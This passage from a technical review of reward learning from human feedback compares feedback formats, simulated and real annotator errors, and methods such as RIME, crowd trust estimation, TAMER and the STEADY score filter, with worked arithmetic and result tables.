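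The method models comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and ratings with a series of thresholds. A clip gets a 4 if its quality, plus some random error, falls between the third and fourth thresholds. Because the method learns the thresholds, it doesn't have to treat a score of 8 as a return of 8, and the steps between scores can be uneven.

Demonstrations and stops require a further quantity, the action value, which is the return the agent can expect after taking a certain action. At each step of a demonstration, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × action value). For stops, the method calculates how much worse each action was than the best available one and adds up these shortfalls, with older ones counting less. The chance that the person stops the agent at a given step is

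1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

where λ measures how impatient the person is. With λ = 1, a shortfall of 0.5 leads to a stop 39% of the time and a shortfall of 2 leads to one 86% of the time.

Checking every possible reward would take far too long, so a neural network estimates the reward in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. A second network estimates action values. Training adjusts both networks to make the collected answers probable, with penalties for departing from a simple starting assumption and for reward estimates that contradict the action values.

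Baur and colleagues compared four feedback formats using simulated annotators on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In the main test, the number of labels varied by format. The grids had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, had 32 demonstrations and 256 labels in each of the other formats. Agents trained on all four formats received all of these labels, so on the grids they learned from 385 labels, while agents trained only on comparisons learned from 64.

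The researchers therefore ran another test with a fixed total of 64 labels on the grids and 256 in LunarLander, divided among the formats in use. In the table, 0 is the performance of an agent acting at random and 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task and budget | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
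| Cliff grid, separate budgets | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Cliff grid, fixed total | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 99 | 62 |
| Sparse grid, separate budgets | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 94 | 100 |
| Sparse grid, fixed total | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 | 88 | 53 |
| Trap grid, separate budgets | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 82 | 95 |
| Trap grid, fixed total | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 56 | 46 |
| LunarLander, separate budgets | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 106 | 94 |
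| LunarLander, fixed total | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 101 | 112 |

(The other two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, were too easy to separate the formats. With a fixed total, every format and mixture scored above 97.)

In a plain-language summary of *MAVRL*, the researchers wrote that combining formats "reliably beat using any single type alone". That holds on the grids when the mixture gets more labels than each single format. When the total number of labels was the same, the four-way mixture only tied with ratings on the cliff grid and did worse than comparisons on the other two. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone did best under both budgets. The better evidence for combining formats comes from pairing demonstrations, which show one good route in detail, with ratings, which cover the rest of the map. With the same number of labels, this pair far outperformed either format alone on the cliff and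 sparse grids.

These scores are rough averages of ten runs, with standard errors often around 10 points on the cliff and sparse grids. On the cliff grid, the score for demonstrations alone fell from 80 to 45 when the budget rose from one demonstration to as many as 64 labels, a drop that is hard to attribute to the number of labels. In the fixed-total test, an automated search also chose how to divide the labels, judging each division by the true reward. Anyone collecting feedback from people would have to guess the best division, because they would still be trying to find the true reward.

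The joint model's advantage over averaging is clearer. Baur and colleagues also trained separate reward models and averaged them, much as in the earlier study. The averaged rewards scored 55 on the cliff grid, 47 on the trap grid and 60 in LunarLander, compared with 100, 95 and 94 for the joint model. So averaging, rather than the formats, may explain some of the disappointing results in Walker2d, although they didn't test their method there.

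### When the assumed reliability is wrong

Combining formats in this way requires an assumption about how reliable people are in each. For comparisons and demonstrations, the rationality coefficient β represents this reliability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

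Suppose two clips have true returns of 3 and 2, and an annotator picks the worse one by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 1, this answer has a 27% probability under the true reward, so it is only mild evidence against that reward. At β = 5 the probability is 0.7%, and at β = 10 it is 0.005%, so the learner treats one mistake as almost conclusive evidence against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this probability falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the annotator makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. Assuming too low a value mostly makes the learner cautious.

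They also tried measuring β in simulated grid worlds. They gave each annotator four known rewards to pursue, collected five answers for each, and found the β that best fitted all 20. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new answers. With very unreliable annotators, this worked much better than assuming β = 1 and about as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with annotators who were short-sighted or noticed only the most intense moments, but not with those who were too optimistic about what would happen.

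Reliability also affects which format is most informative. When answers were equally reliable in every format, demonstrations were most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A careless demonstrator may go to places that reveal nothing about the reward. In a comparison, the learner chooses the two clips, so even a careless answer concerns something it needs to learn.

Underestimating people's reliability is safer than overestimating it when interpreting their answers, but it can still make a program choose the wrong feedback format to request. In one simulation, people were very good at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1), but the program used β = 1 for both, so it undervalued comparisons and requested the wrong format too often.

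Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. Measuring β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose between the formats. However, the researchers deliberately made demonstrating difficult by making the controls slippery, so the study doesn't show that people are generally worse at demonstrations.

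Baur and colleagues tested the same problem in their joint model by making one format at a time unreliable while the model still treated it as reliable. On the cliff grid, very noisy comparisons lowered the four-way mixture's score only from 100 to 90, and misjudged ratings or stops made no difference, but a noisy demonstration lowered it to 38. The grids had only one demonstration, and the model, with β set at 10, treated every step of it as reliable. A single bad recording therefore did more damage than 64 bad comparisons and outweighed 384 sound labels. For crowdworkers, a demonstration from someone who can't control the robot may be worse than none unless the learner has a realistic estimate of their skill.

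### What programs can supply and people cannot

The simulated demonstrations in these studies are therefore a best case. Metz and colleagues' experiments show how much a reward model can learn from 10,000 recordings of trained agents, each the best of several attempts. This is of limited help in deciding whether to ask novices for demonstrations. Their corrections use the same recordings, so those results have the same limitation.

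To give a description, a person would have to look at a group of similar steps, understand what they have in common, and estimate their average value on a scale that is consistent across 10,000 groups. The program calculated this value by averaging the true rewards. Metz and colleagues accept that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult, although they mention earlier work in which people ranked clusters. Until someone tests this with people, the strong results for descriptions show mainly that direct information about the reward at each step is valuable.

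In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), human participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated rater would rate alike. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

The hardest problem is deciding how much feedback each format should get for a fair comparison. Metz and colleagues gave each format 10,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. If a correction took a minute, which seems optimistic for a robot with six joints, 10,000 corrections would take 167 hours. An experiment that gives both formats the same number of labels could therefore be giving corrections 12 to 20 times as much human work as comparisons.

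The same applies to the results in LunarLander, where 32 demonstrations easily beat 256 comparisons. If each demonstration took a minute, including failed attempts, the annotators could have made between 384 and 640 comparisons in the same time. Demonstrations might still have won, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. If each demonstration took only 20 seconds, the 256 comparisons would have taken longer than the demonstrations.

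Giving feedback takes effort as well as time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two separate groups of 12 people, one answering comparison questions and the other correcting a robot by moving it by hand. Average ratings of physical demand were 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the robot, and the researchers found no sign that comparisons required more mental work. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes measuring both the time per question and the mental load, since good-or-bad labels are quick and easy to give but the agent needs more of them.

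Accounting for the time and mental effort of giving feedback could also change which format a program chooses. Ghosal and colleagues selected questions by how much information the answer would provide, and left time and effort for future work. If a demonstration provided three times as much information as a comparison but took ten times as long, their program would ask for the demonstration, even though ten comparisons would take the same time and could provide up to about three times as much information as the demonstration.

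## Simulated labelling errors and the methods that tolerate them

Programs that stand in for human annotators can also copy some of their mistakes, so researchers can control how many labels are wrong and which ones. Both matter. An agent can cope with many wrong answers about clips that are nearly alike, but it may not learn at all if one annotator in four always favours the worse clip.

### The error types in B-Pref

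Kimin Lee and colleagues (2021) published *B-Pref*, a benchmark with deliberately imperfect scripted annotators that many later studies reuse. Each annotator computes the true returns R(A) and R(B) from the benchmark reward, then departs from the correct answer in a different way.

| Fault | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent choice | Picks A with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))] |
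| Random flips | Picks the better clip, then swaps the label with probability ε |
| Attention to the end | Multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H − t), with γ below 1, before adding up the returns |
| Skipped questions | Gives no label if the higher of the two returns is below a threshold |
| Ties | Gives the label (0.5, 0.5) if the returns differ by less than a threshold |

Inconsistent choice simulates errors by sampling answers from the Bradley-Terry model, which reward-model training also uses to interpret answers. Because training already assumes errors of this kind, they do little harm. Random flips are harder to tolerate because they are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones.

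A simulated labeller that gives more weight to the end of a clip makes systematic errors. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it (γ = 0.9), the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. A robot that walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles can therefore lose to one that shuffles throughout.

Skipped questions and ties do less harm than randomly flipped labels. The simulated annotator skips a question when neither clip shows enough good behaviour to judge, and the amount required rises as the agent improves. A skip wastes some time but adds no false information, and a tie between two nearly equal clips is roughly correct. Lee and colleagues found that agents performed poorly with only 10% of labels randomly flipped.

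### Errors that depend on what the clips show

People are more likely to confuse two similar clips than to prefer a fall to a clean walk. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the chance of a flip depend on the clips themselves. In one version, the chance is

min(1, 1/D²)

where D is the distance between the two clips' recorded states and actions. Clips at a distance of 2 get the wrong label 25% of the time, and clips at a distance of 5 get it 4% of the time. Another version puts the errors on pairs where one robot uses much larger joint forces than the other, because violent movement can look unstable. A third flips the pairs whose predicted returns are closest under the current reward model, so the errors move as the model learns. The researchers also combined these patterns.

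RIME, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to filter out randomly flipped preference labels. It checks each label against the reward model's prediction, keeps the labels that fit, and discards or reverses those that fit badly. If the model gives option A a 95% chance of being preferred and the label says B, the loss is 3.0, which is high enough to stand out. If the model gives A a 52% chance, the loss is 0.65 when the label says A and 0.73 when it says B, which is too small a difference to reliably separate wrong labels from right ones.

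The table gives the mean return over five runs for agents trained with RIME on each of three simulated robots. The agents learned from 1,000 comparisons, or 4,000 for the Quadruped.

| Where the errors fall | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 30% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Quadruped, 10% wrong | Quadruped, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (random flips) | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 | 575 | 313 |
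| Similar clips | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 | 443 | 214 |
| Large force differences | 642 | 440 | 905 | 625 | 568 | 216 |
| Close predictions | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar clips with close predictions | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 | 326 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every pattern in the table did more damage than random flips. With 40% of labels wrong on HalfCheetah, the agent's return was 309 with random flips and 2 with errors on close predictions. On Walker, however, several patterns did less damage than random flips. Errors tied to large movements were also often easy to handle on robot-arm tasks. In a button-pressing task with 40% of labels wrong, the return was 2,907 with these errors, compared with 1,238 with random flips and 68 with errors on close predictions. Many of the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the return of 575 on Quadruped has a standard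 deviation of 270.

Li and colleagues also ran three methods that have no filter. PEBBLE is the standard system that the others build on. RUNE adds a bonus for exploring where the reward estimate is uncertain, and SURF uses its own reward model to label extra pairs. SURF often did worst, probably because it copied labelling errors onto the new pairs. They report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

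By the mean returns in the paper, another method came first in 81% of cases on HalfCheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped. Those percentages make RIME look worse than it was, because if all four methods were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time by chance. RIME was therefore no better than its rivals on HalfCheetah, better on Walker, and much better on Quadruped. With 10% random flips on Quadruped, its return was 575 and the best unfiltered method's was 268. But RIME could also fail severely. When 40% of HalfCheetah labels were wrong and the errors fell on similar clips with close predictions, its return was practically zero and PEBBLE's was 280.

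The harshest error patterns are also the least realistic. When predicted returns are close, the program mislabels every selected pair, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart guesses correctly half the time. People would have to guess on 80% of pairs to get 40% of the labels wrong. The experiments therefore show that a filter for random flips can fail, but it would probably fail less badly with confused people.

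AI annotators produce a more natural pattern of errors. Li and colleagues had three versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that accepts images and text, compare pictures from CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest version got 46% of the pairs wrong. An agent trained on its labels still reached a return of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same share of random flips. Most of the model's errors were on pairs in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so the agent could still learn to keep the pole upright from the remaining labels. In a harder robot football task, the three versions got 30% to 46% of pairs wrong, and no agent trained with either kind of error solved the task.

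If designers know where people make mistakes, they can leave those comparisons out. When the errors in Walker fell on similar clips, Li and colleagues discarded the most similar pairs, in the same proportion as the known error rate, and this consistently beat RIME alone. Keeping only the least similar half of the pairs, without using the true error rate, still helped at 30% and 40% errors. With real annotators, the difficulty is finding out which comparisons they get wrong.

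### What happens as flips approach half

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested higher rates of random flips on Quadruped. Their agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, so bad labels couldn't lead it to produce worse clips for the next round of questions. Before using any labels, it learned from the recordings which situations tend to follow from which actions. It then used the 2,000 comparisons to steer and fine-tune what it had learned, rather than to train a reward model from scratch.

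With up to 20% of labels flipped, the new system's average performance on running, walking, standing and jumping declined gradually and stayed above that of all the rival methods. As the share of flipped labels approached 50%, performance dropped for both the new system and DPPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, and the new system's advantage shrank.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an annotator would pick clip A without flips, and let ε be the chance of a flip. The chance that the dataset records a preference for A is then

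(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B 90% of the time, and a simulation then flips some of their labels at random. If it flips 20% of the labels, 74% of them will favor A on average, and if it flips 40%, 58% will. A is still preferred more often than B, so enough labels can recover the order. If it flips 50%, the labels for every pair of clips split evenly on average, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

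The number of labels needed rises steeply before that point. For closely matched clips, reaching the same precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A fixed set of 2,000 labels can therefore be enough at modest error rates and quickly become too small as the rate rises. The 46% error rate in CartPole was less harmful because most of the errors were on similar pictures, and far fewer were on pictures that clearly differed.

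When more than 50% of labels are flipped, the signal returns with the opposite sign. With 80% flipped, only 26% of labels favour A, and reversing every label restores the 74% that 20% flips would have given. But the labels alone don't show whether to reverse them, because people who wanted the opposite behaviour would give the same answers. A few questions with known answers can distinguish the two cases. An annotator who gets 80% of answers wrong has less than a 1% chance of getting more than five of ten such questions right.

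A benchmark reward is not always a suitable standard for judging whether labels are correct. In one dataset that Yang and colleagues examined, human labels contradicted the benchmark reward 60% of the time, but the labellers may have been judging something it left out.

Reversal also requires consistent errors. If half of a crowd always answers correctly and the other half always gives the opposite answer, the pooled labels are 50% wrong and useless. But if the dataset records who gave each answer, both halves are perfectly informative once someone identifies which half is reversed.

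### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The simplest way to use several annotators is to ask them the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five people each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

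If five people each label correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 84%. If all five make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%. This could happen if the camera angle hides a fall, or if everyone thinks the instructions ask for distance when the researchers care about balance.

A mixture of shared and separate mistakes gives a result in between. Suppose everyone mislabels the same 20% of pairs, and each person independently labels the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five people is right only 79% of the time, and no larger group could exceed 80%.

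Even when mistakes are independent, repeating questions may be a poor use of a limited number of answers. A thousand answers could label 1,000 pairs once each with 70% accuracy, or 200 pairs by majority vote of five with 84% accuracy. If the (1 − 2ε)² factor is taken as a rough measure of the information in a label, the single answers are equivalent to 160 error-free labels and the majority votes to 91. Repetition is more useful when clips are scarce or when researchers need to measure how reliable people are.

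A majority vote also counts everyone equally. If errors are independent, the best weight for a person who is right with probability q is ln(q / (1 − q)). This gives 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one person at 90% should outvote five at 60%. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their answer counts as a vote for the opposite one. These weights depend on q, which is difficult to estimate without an answer key.

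### Estimating reliability from crowd labels

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate workers' reliability and the scores of the items they compare. They use the Bradley-Terry model and give each worker a separate β between −1 and 1. A worker with a negative β tends to choose the worse item.

The procedure starts with rough guesses and alternates between two calculations. To update a worker's β, it goes through the worker's answers and computes d for each one, which is the current score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected item. The new value is

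β = Σd / (2Σκd²)

where κ starts at ¼ and shrinks as the predicted choice becomes more one-sided. Suppose a worker has judged four pairs, each with a score difference of 1, and κ is still ¼. If the worker chose the higher-scoring item three times, the d values add up to 2, the denominator is also 2, and β is 1. Two such choices give β = 0, and one gives β = −1.

The procedure then holds the β values fixed and recalculates the item scores. Answers from workers with β near zero have almost no effect, and answers from workers with negative β count in reverse. The new scores change the reliability estimates, so the procedure repeats both calculations until the values stabilize.

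Shejole and colleagues tested this on real crowd labels. One dataset has about 250,000 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The other has about 12,000 comparisons in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Estimating reliability raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.0% to 79.2% for the photographs and from 68.0% to 69.6% for the passages. (Crowd-BT, a method from 2013 that estimates how often each worker answers correctly, reached 70.0% on the passages.)

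The gain on the photographs was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions about people with large age differences. To test harder conditions, Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. Even when these simulated workers made up 44% of the total, the methods that estimate reliability remained accurate, while the plain Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate.

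The number of answers per worker also affects accuracy. The photograph dataset has about 61 answers per worker and the passage dataset about 19. In simulations with a fixed total number of comparisons, spreading them over more workers made every method less accurate, because there was less evidence about each worker. These tests involved ranking a fixed set of items, not training an agent.

### Reversing a contrary annotator while the agent learns

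Training an agent makes the problem harder, because a mistaken reward changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the clips that people judge next. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value for each annotator to PEBBLE. As in Shejole and colleagues' model, the value multiplies the difference between two predicted returns, and it can be negative. Annotators don't need to judge the same pairs. The method works as follows:

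1. The reward model starts by predicting the same return for every clip, and every annotator starts with the same small positive trust. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley-Terry update, and the more numerous side determines its direction.
2. As the reward model begins to separate good clips from bad ones, the method compares each annotator's answers with its predictions. Agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it, with larger changes when the predicted gap is large.
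3. The method rescales the trust values so that they lie between −1 and 1 and the largest has a size of 1. This prevents one person's value from growing without limit.
4. Answers from people with trust near zero get less weight in the next reward update. Answers from people with strongly negative trust keep their weight but count in reverse.

As an example of step 2, suppose the predicted returns of two clips differ by 2 and an annotator's trust is 0.5. The model gives a 73% chance that this person will choose the higher-scoring clip. If they do, the upward push on trust is (1 − 0.73) × 2, or 0.54. If they don't, the downward push is 0.73 × 2, or 1.46. The average push is −0.46 for someone who guesses, so their trust falls toward zero, and +0.34 for someone who is right 90% of the time. For someone who always chooses the lower-scoring clip, every push is downward, and their trust becomes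 negative.

The method can also learn the exact opposite of the intended reward, because changing the sign of every predicted return and every trust value leaves the predicted answers the same. The labels therefore fit equally well whether three people are right and one is contrary, or the reverse. The method relies on the majority in step 1 to choose between these two explanations.

Hosseini and colleagues checked this in 200 small simulations without an agent. With three reliable annotators and one contrary one, the method found the right direction every time. When the reward model started with large random predictions, the method succeeded only 36% of the time, because those predictions could determine which annotators it treated as reliable before the majority had any influence. With one reliable annotator and three contrary ones, the method always learned the reverse of the true reward.

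They then trained agents with four simulated annotators, one of whom was contrary. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often. PEBBLE almost never succeeded, and neither did MCP, which blends labelled pairs to reduce the effect of bad labels. On HalfCheetah, the new method's return was about 800, compared with at most 570 for the others. The differences were smaller when the contrary annotator was replaced with one who answered at random. RIME and MCP don't use information about who gave each label, so the comparison mainly shows the value of recording it.

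A consistently contrary annotator can be more useful than a random one, because reversing the contrary annotator's answers recovers the information in them. On Walker with 500 comparisons, two reliable annotators and three random ones produced a return of 263. Replacing one random annotator with a contrary one raised the return to 533. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

These results depend on people having stable habits. When a simulated annotator was contrary only half the time, the method mostly ignored their answers. It also gives each person a single trust value, so it can't represent someone who judges falls well but confuses two similar walks. Hosseini and colleagues leave modelling reliability that varies by question to future work. They used no human labels, so it is unclear how often crowdworkers are contrary enough for reversal to help. The model would fit someone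 who misreads which button means "better" well, but not someone who answers carelessly.

Hosseini and colleagues also warn that their method could override a legitimate minority preference. Suppose most annotators want a robot to hurry and a few want it to move slowly. The method may assign negative trust to those few and treat their answers as further evidence for speed. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead divide people into a chosen number of groups and learn a separate reward for each. Their method assigns each person to the group whose reward best explains their good-or-bad labels, retrains the rewards on the new groups, and repeats. It also trains each reward a little on labels from people outside its group, to keep a small group's reward from fitting a few odd labels.

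### Choosing which questions to ask

These methods make better use of answers people have already given. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) adds a way to choose which questions to ask. The agent receives the ordinary reward from its environment, and annotators also mark some of its actions as right or wrong. If an annotator is right with probability C, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action was the best one by C/(1 − C). Two such marks from the same annotator multiply the odds by 16 if C = 0.8, but by 0.18 if C = 0.3, so approval from someone who is usually wrong counts against the action.

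After each episode, the program estimates how likely each action was to be the best available and requests feedback on the most uncertain ones. It then starts from the policy learned from the environment's reward and alternates between updating its estimates of the best actions and its estimates of the annotators.

The researchers simulated four annotators, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. On the most restrictive map of Frozen Lake, a small grid game, a score for overall learning speed was 0 without feedback, 19 with feedback on random actions and 26 with feedback on uncertain actions. On an open map with many good routes, choosing which actions to get feedback on made little difference. In a diabetes simulator where the agent controls insulin doses, a virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions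 and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones, so most of the improvement came from having feedback at all.

The simulated annotators were equally accurate on easy and hard questions, which favours this approach. If the agent is uncertain because two actions are almost equally good, people may also find them hard to judge, and asking about them would raise the error rate. For comparisons, this would concentrate mistakes on pairs with close predictions, where RIME did badly on HalfCheetah. But an agent can also be uncertain about something obvious to a person, such as whether a new way of moving counts as a fall, and these questions are the most worth asking. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect human feedback, which could show how often people and agents are uncertain about the same questions.

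## Crowdworkers giving good-or-bad labels and scores from 0 to 10

Researchers chose the error rates in those simulations. Measuring how often real people contradict themselves requires showing them the same clip twice, which few researchers do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported such a check. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) ran this check for two feedback formats on one robot task, to test the common belief that numeric scores are too noisy to learn from.

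### A hidden repeat

A robot arm had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. Each three-second clip showed a single action, which moved the gripper four or five centimetres left, right, forward, backward or down. The clips ran in order through six attempts by a partly trained agent, three of which succeeded.

Yu and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them only for a record of at least 50 approved jobs and a 95% approval rate. After reading short instructions and watching a video of a person pressing the button, 45 workers labelled each clip good or bad and the other 45 scored it from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. The scale had no negative numbers because they would have hinted at where good ends and bad begins. Each worker judged 100 clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't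 noticed the repeat.

Labels saved almost no time, despite their reputation for being quick. The job took 29 minutes 22 seconds on average with labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores, a difference of less than a fifth of a second per clip. These times are a rough measure because they cover the whole job, including the consent form and any breaks. Yu and colleagues didn't ask workers how tiring the job was.

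### How often people agreed with themselves

The first row of the table shows how often workers gave a clip the same answer both times. The second row shows how often they would have done so by clicking at random, with every answer equally likely.

| | Good or bad | Score, exact match | Score, within 1 point | Score, within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 76.3% | 25.2% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
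| Random clicking | 50% | 9.1% | 25.6% | 40.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than labels if they have to match exactly, but that the difference disappears with a tolerance of two points. The tolerance makes chance agreement more likely, though still less likely than the 50% for labels. The bigger problem is that people rarely use a whole scale evenly. Someone who picked at random among the five scores from 5 to 9 would land within two points of their first answer 76% of the time, close to the real workers' 77.7%. The workers' consistency could therefore reflect stable opinions, a narrow range of scores, or both. A fairer test would count how often a worker's score moved from one side of their own average to the other, but Yu and colleagues don't report this.

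The figure for labels is easier to interpret. If each worker has a fixed opinion of each clip but sometimes clicks the wrong button, 76.3% agreement implies that they do so on about 14% of clips. That is more than the 10% of random flips that hurt the simulated agents in B-Pref, although those agents learned from comparisons.

For scores, the percentages in the table imply that the average answer changed by at least 1.4 points. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar amount of change on a very different subject. It asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand about 1,000 questions on social attitudes, on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5, and repeated 22 of them. Answers to the repeated questions changed by 1.54 points on average. Individual workers' averages ranged from 0.45 points to 4.18, which is more than random clicking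 would produce (3.6).

### Drift and differences between workers

Some of the inconsistency in the robot study came from workers becoming more generous or harsher over time. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average score by more than half a point or the share of clips they called good by more than five percentage points. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 harsher. Chance can't explain all of this, because 33 of the 45 workers who gave labels passed the five-point threshold, whereas only about three in ten would have if the 24 in 100 labels that changed had changed at random.

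A statistical test found a significant change in 15 of the 45 workers who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that scores are more sensitive to changes in how people judge. Some of the difference may come from the test itself, because the same change is easier to detect in answers with 11 levels than with two.

On average, a worker's answers also differed significantly from those of 58% of the other workers in the label group and 84% in the score group. This test compares each person's overall mix of answers, not their answers to each clip, so two workers who each called 60 clips good would look identical even if they chose different clips. It shows that people use a scale differently, as the generous and harsh annotators did in the earlier example, but reveals little about whether they disagreed about the robot.

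Yu and colleagues then used a fully trained agent to compute three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from feedback, and compared people's answers with them. The quantities were an action's value relative to the other available actions, its rank among them, and its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would normally do. The formats did not differ significantly on any of the three (p = 0.97, 0.75 and 0.81). An 11-point scale could track these quantities more closely than two labels can, but there was no sign that it did. With 45 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

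### How TAMER learns from approval

To see which format trains a better agent, Yu and colleagues used TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, designed for trainers without technical skills. It predicts how much the person will approve of each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each piece of feedback, it computes

error = feedback − predicted feedback

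and adjusts every weight in its model by a small step size × error × the corresponding feature of the situation and action. If the person gives no feedback, it changes nothing, because they may simply have stopped paying attention.

TAMER treats the action the person would approve of most as the best one. Unlike the reward models described so far, it doesn't add up approval over future steps, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already considered where an action leads. This makes learning fast. In Tetris, their agent cleared about 66 lines by its third game, when the best of the other methods they list cleared five. Several of those methods eventually did far better, with two clearing more than 300,000 lines, but only after thousands of games.

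TAMER can also work without deliberate exploration. Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually pushes its predicted approval below that of another action, so the agent tries that one instead. This requires negative feedback. If the worst possible score is 0 and the agent expects 0 from anything untried, an action that once earned 2 out of 10 looks better than any untried action. Yu and colleagues therefore subtracted 5 from raw scores before giving them to TAMER. But a generous worker who scores bad actions 6 or 7 would still be rewarding them.

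### The STEADY filter

Their solution is a filter called STEADY, which works out from a worker's own scores what that worker means by good and bad. It does the following:

1. It collects the worker's first 20 scores and puts those above the average in a "good" group and the rest in a "bad" group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. When the good scores all lie above the bad ones, this is just the difference between the two averages.
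3. It gives the score a weight, called its confidence, and passes this to TAMER with a plus sign for good or a minus sign for bad.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, it moves the lowest good score to the bad group and the highest bad score to the good group. It makes an exception when the new score is itself the lowest or highest.

The weight is

1 ± a + b

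where a is the share of the score's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and b is the share that lies between its own group's average and the new score. The sign before a is plus if the score lies on the far side of its group's average from the other group, and minus if it lies on the near side.

Suppose a generous worker's first scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10 and 10 (eight instead of 20, for brevity). The average is 7.75, so the scores below it (5, 6, 6, 7) form the bad group and those above it (9, 9, 10, 10) form the good group. The worker then gives a 7, a 5 and an 8. The weights below use a normal curve fitted to each group.

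| New score | Distance if placed with good | Distance if placed with bad | Label | Passed to TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | Bad | −0.86 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | Bad | −1.89 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 3.21 | Bad | −0.95 |

Subtracting 5 would have turned the 7 into a reward of 2. STEADY instead treats the 7 as criticism from this worker, and the 5 as much stronger criticism.

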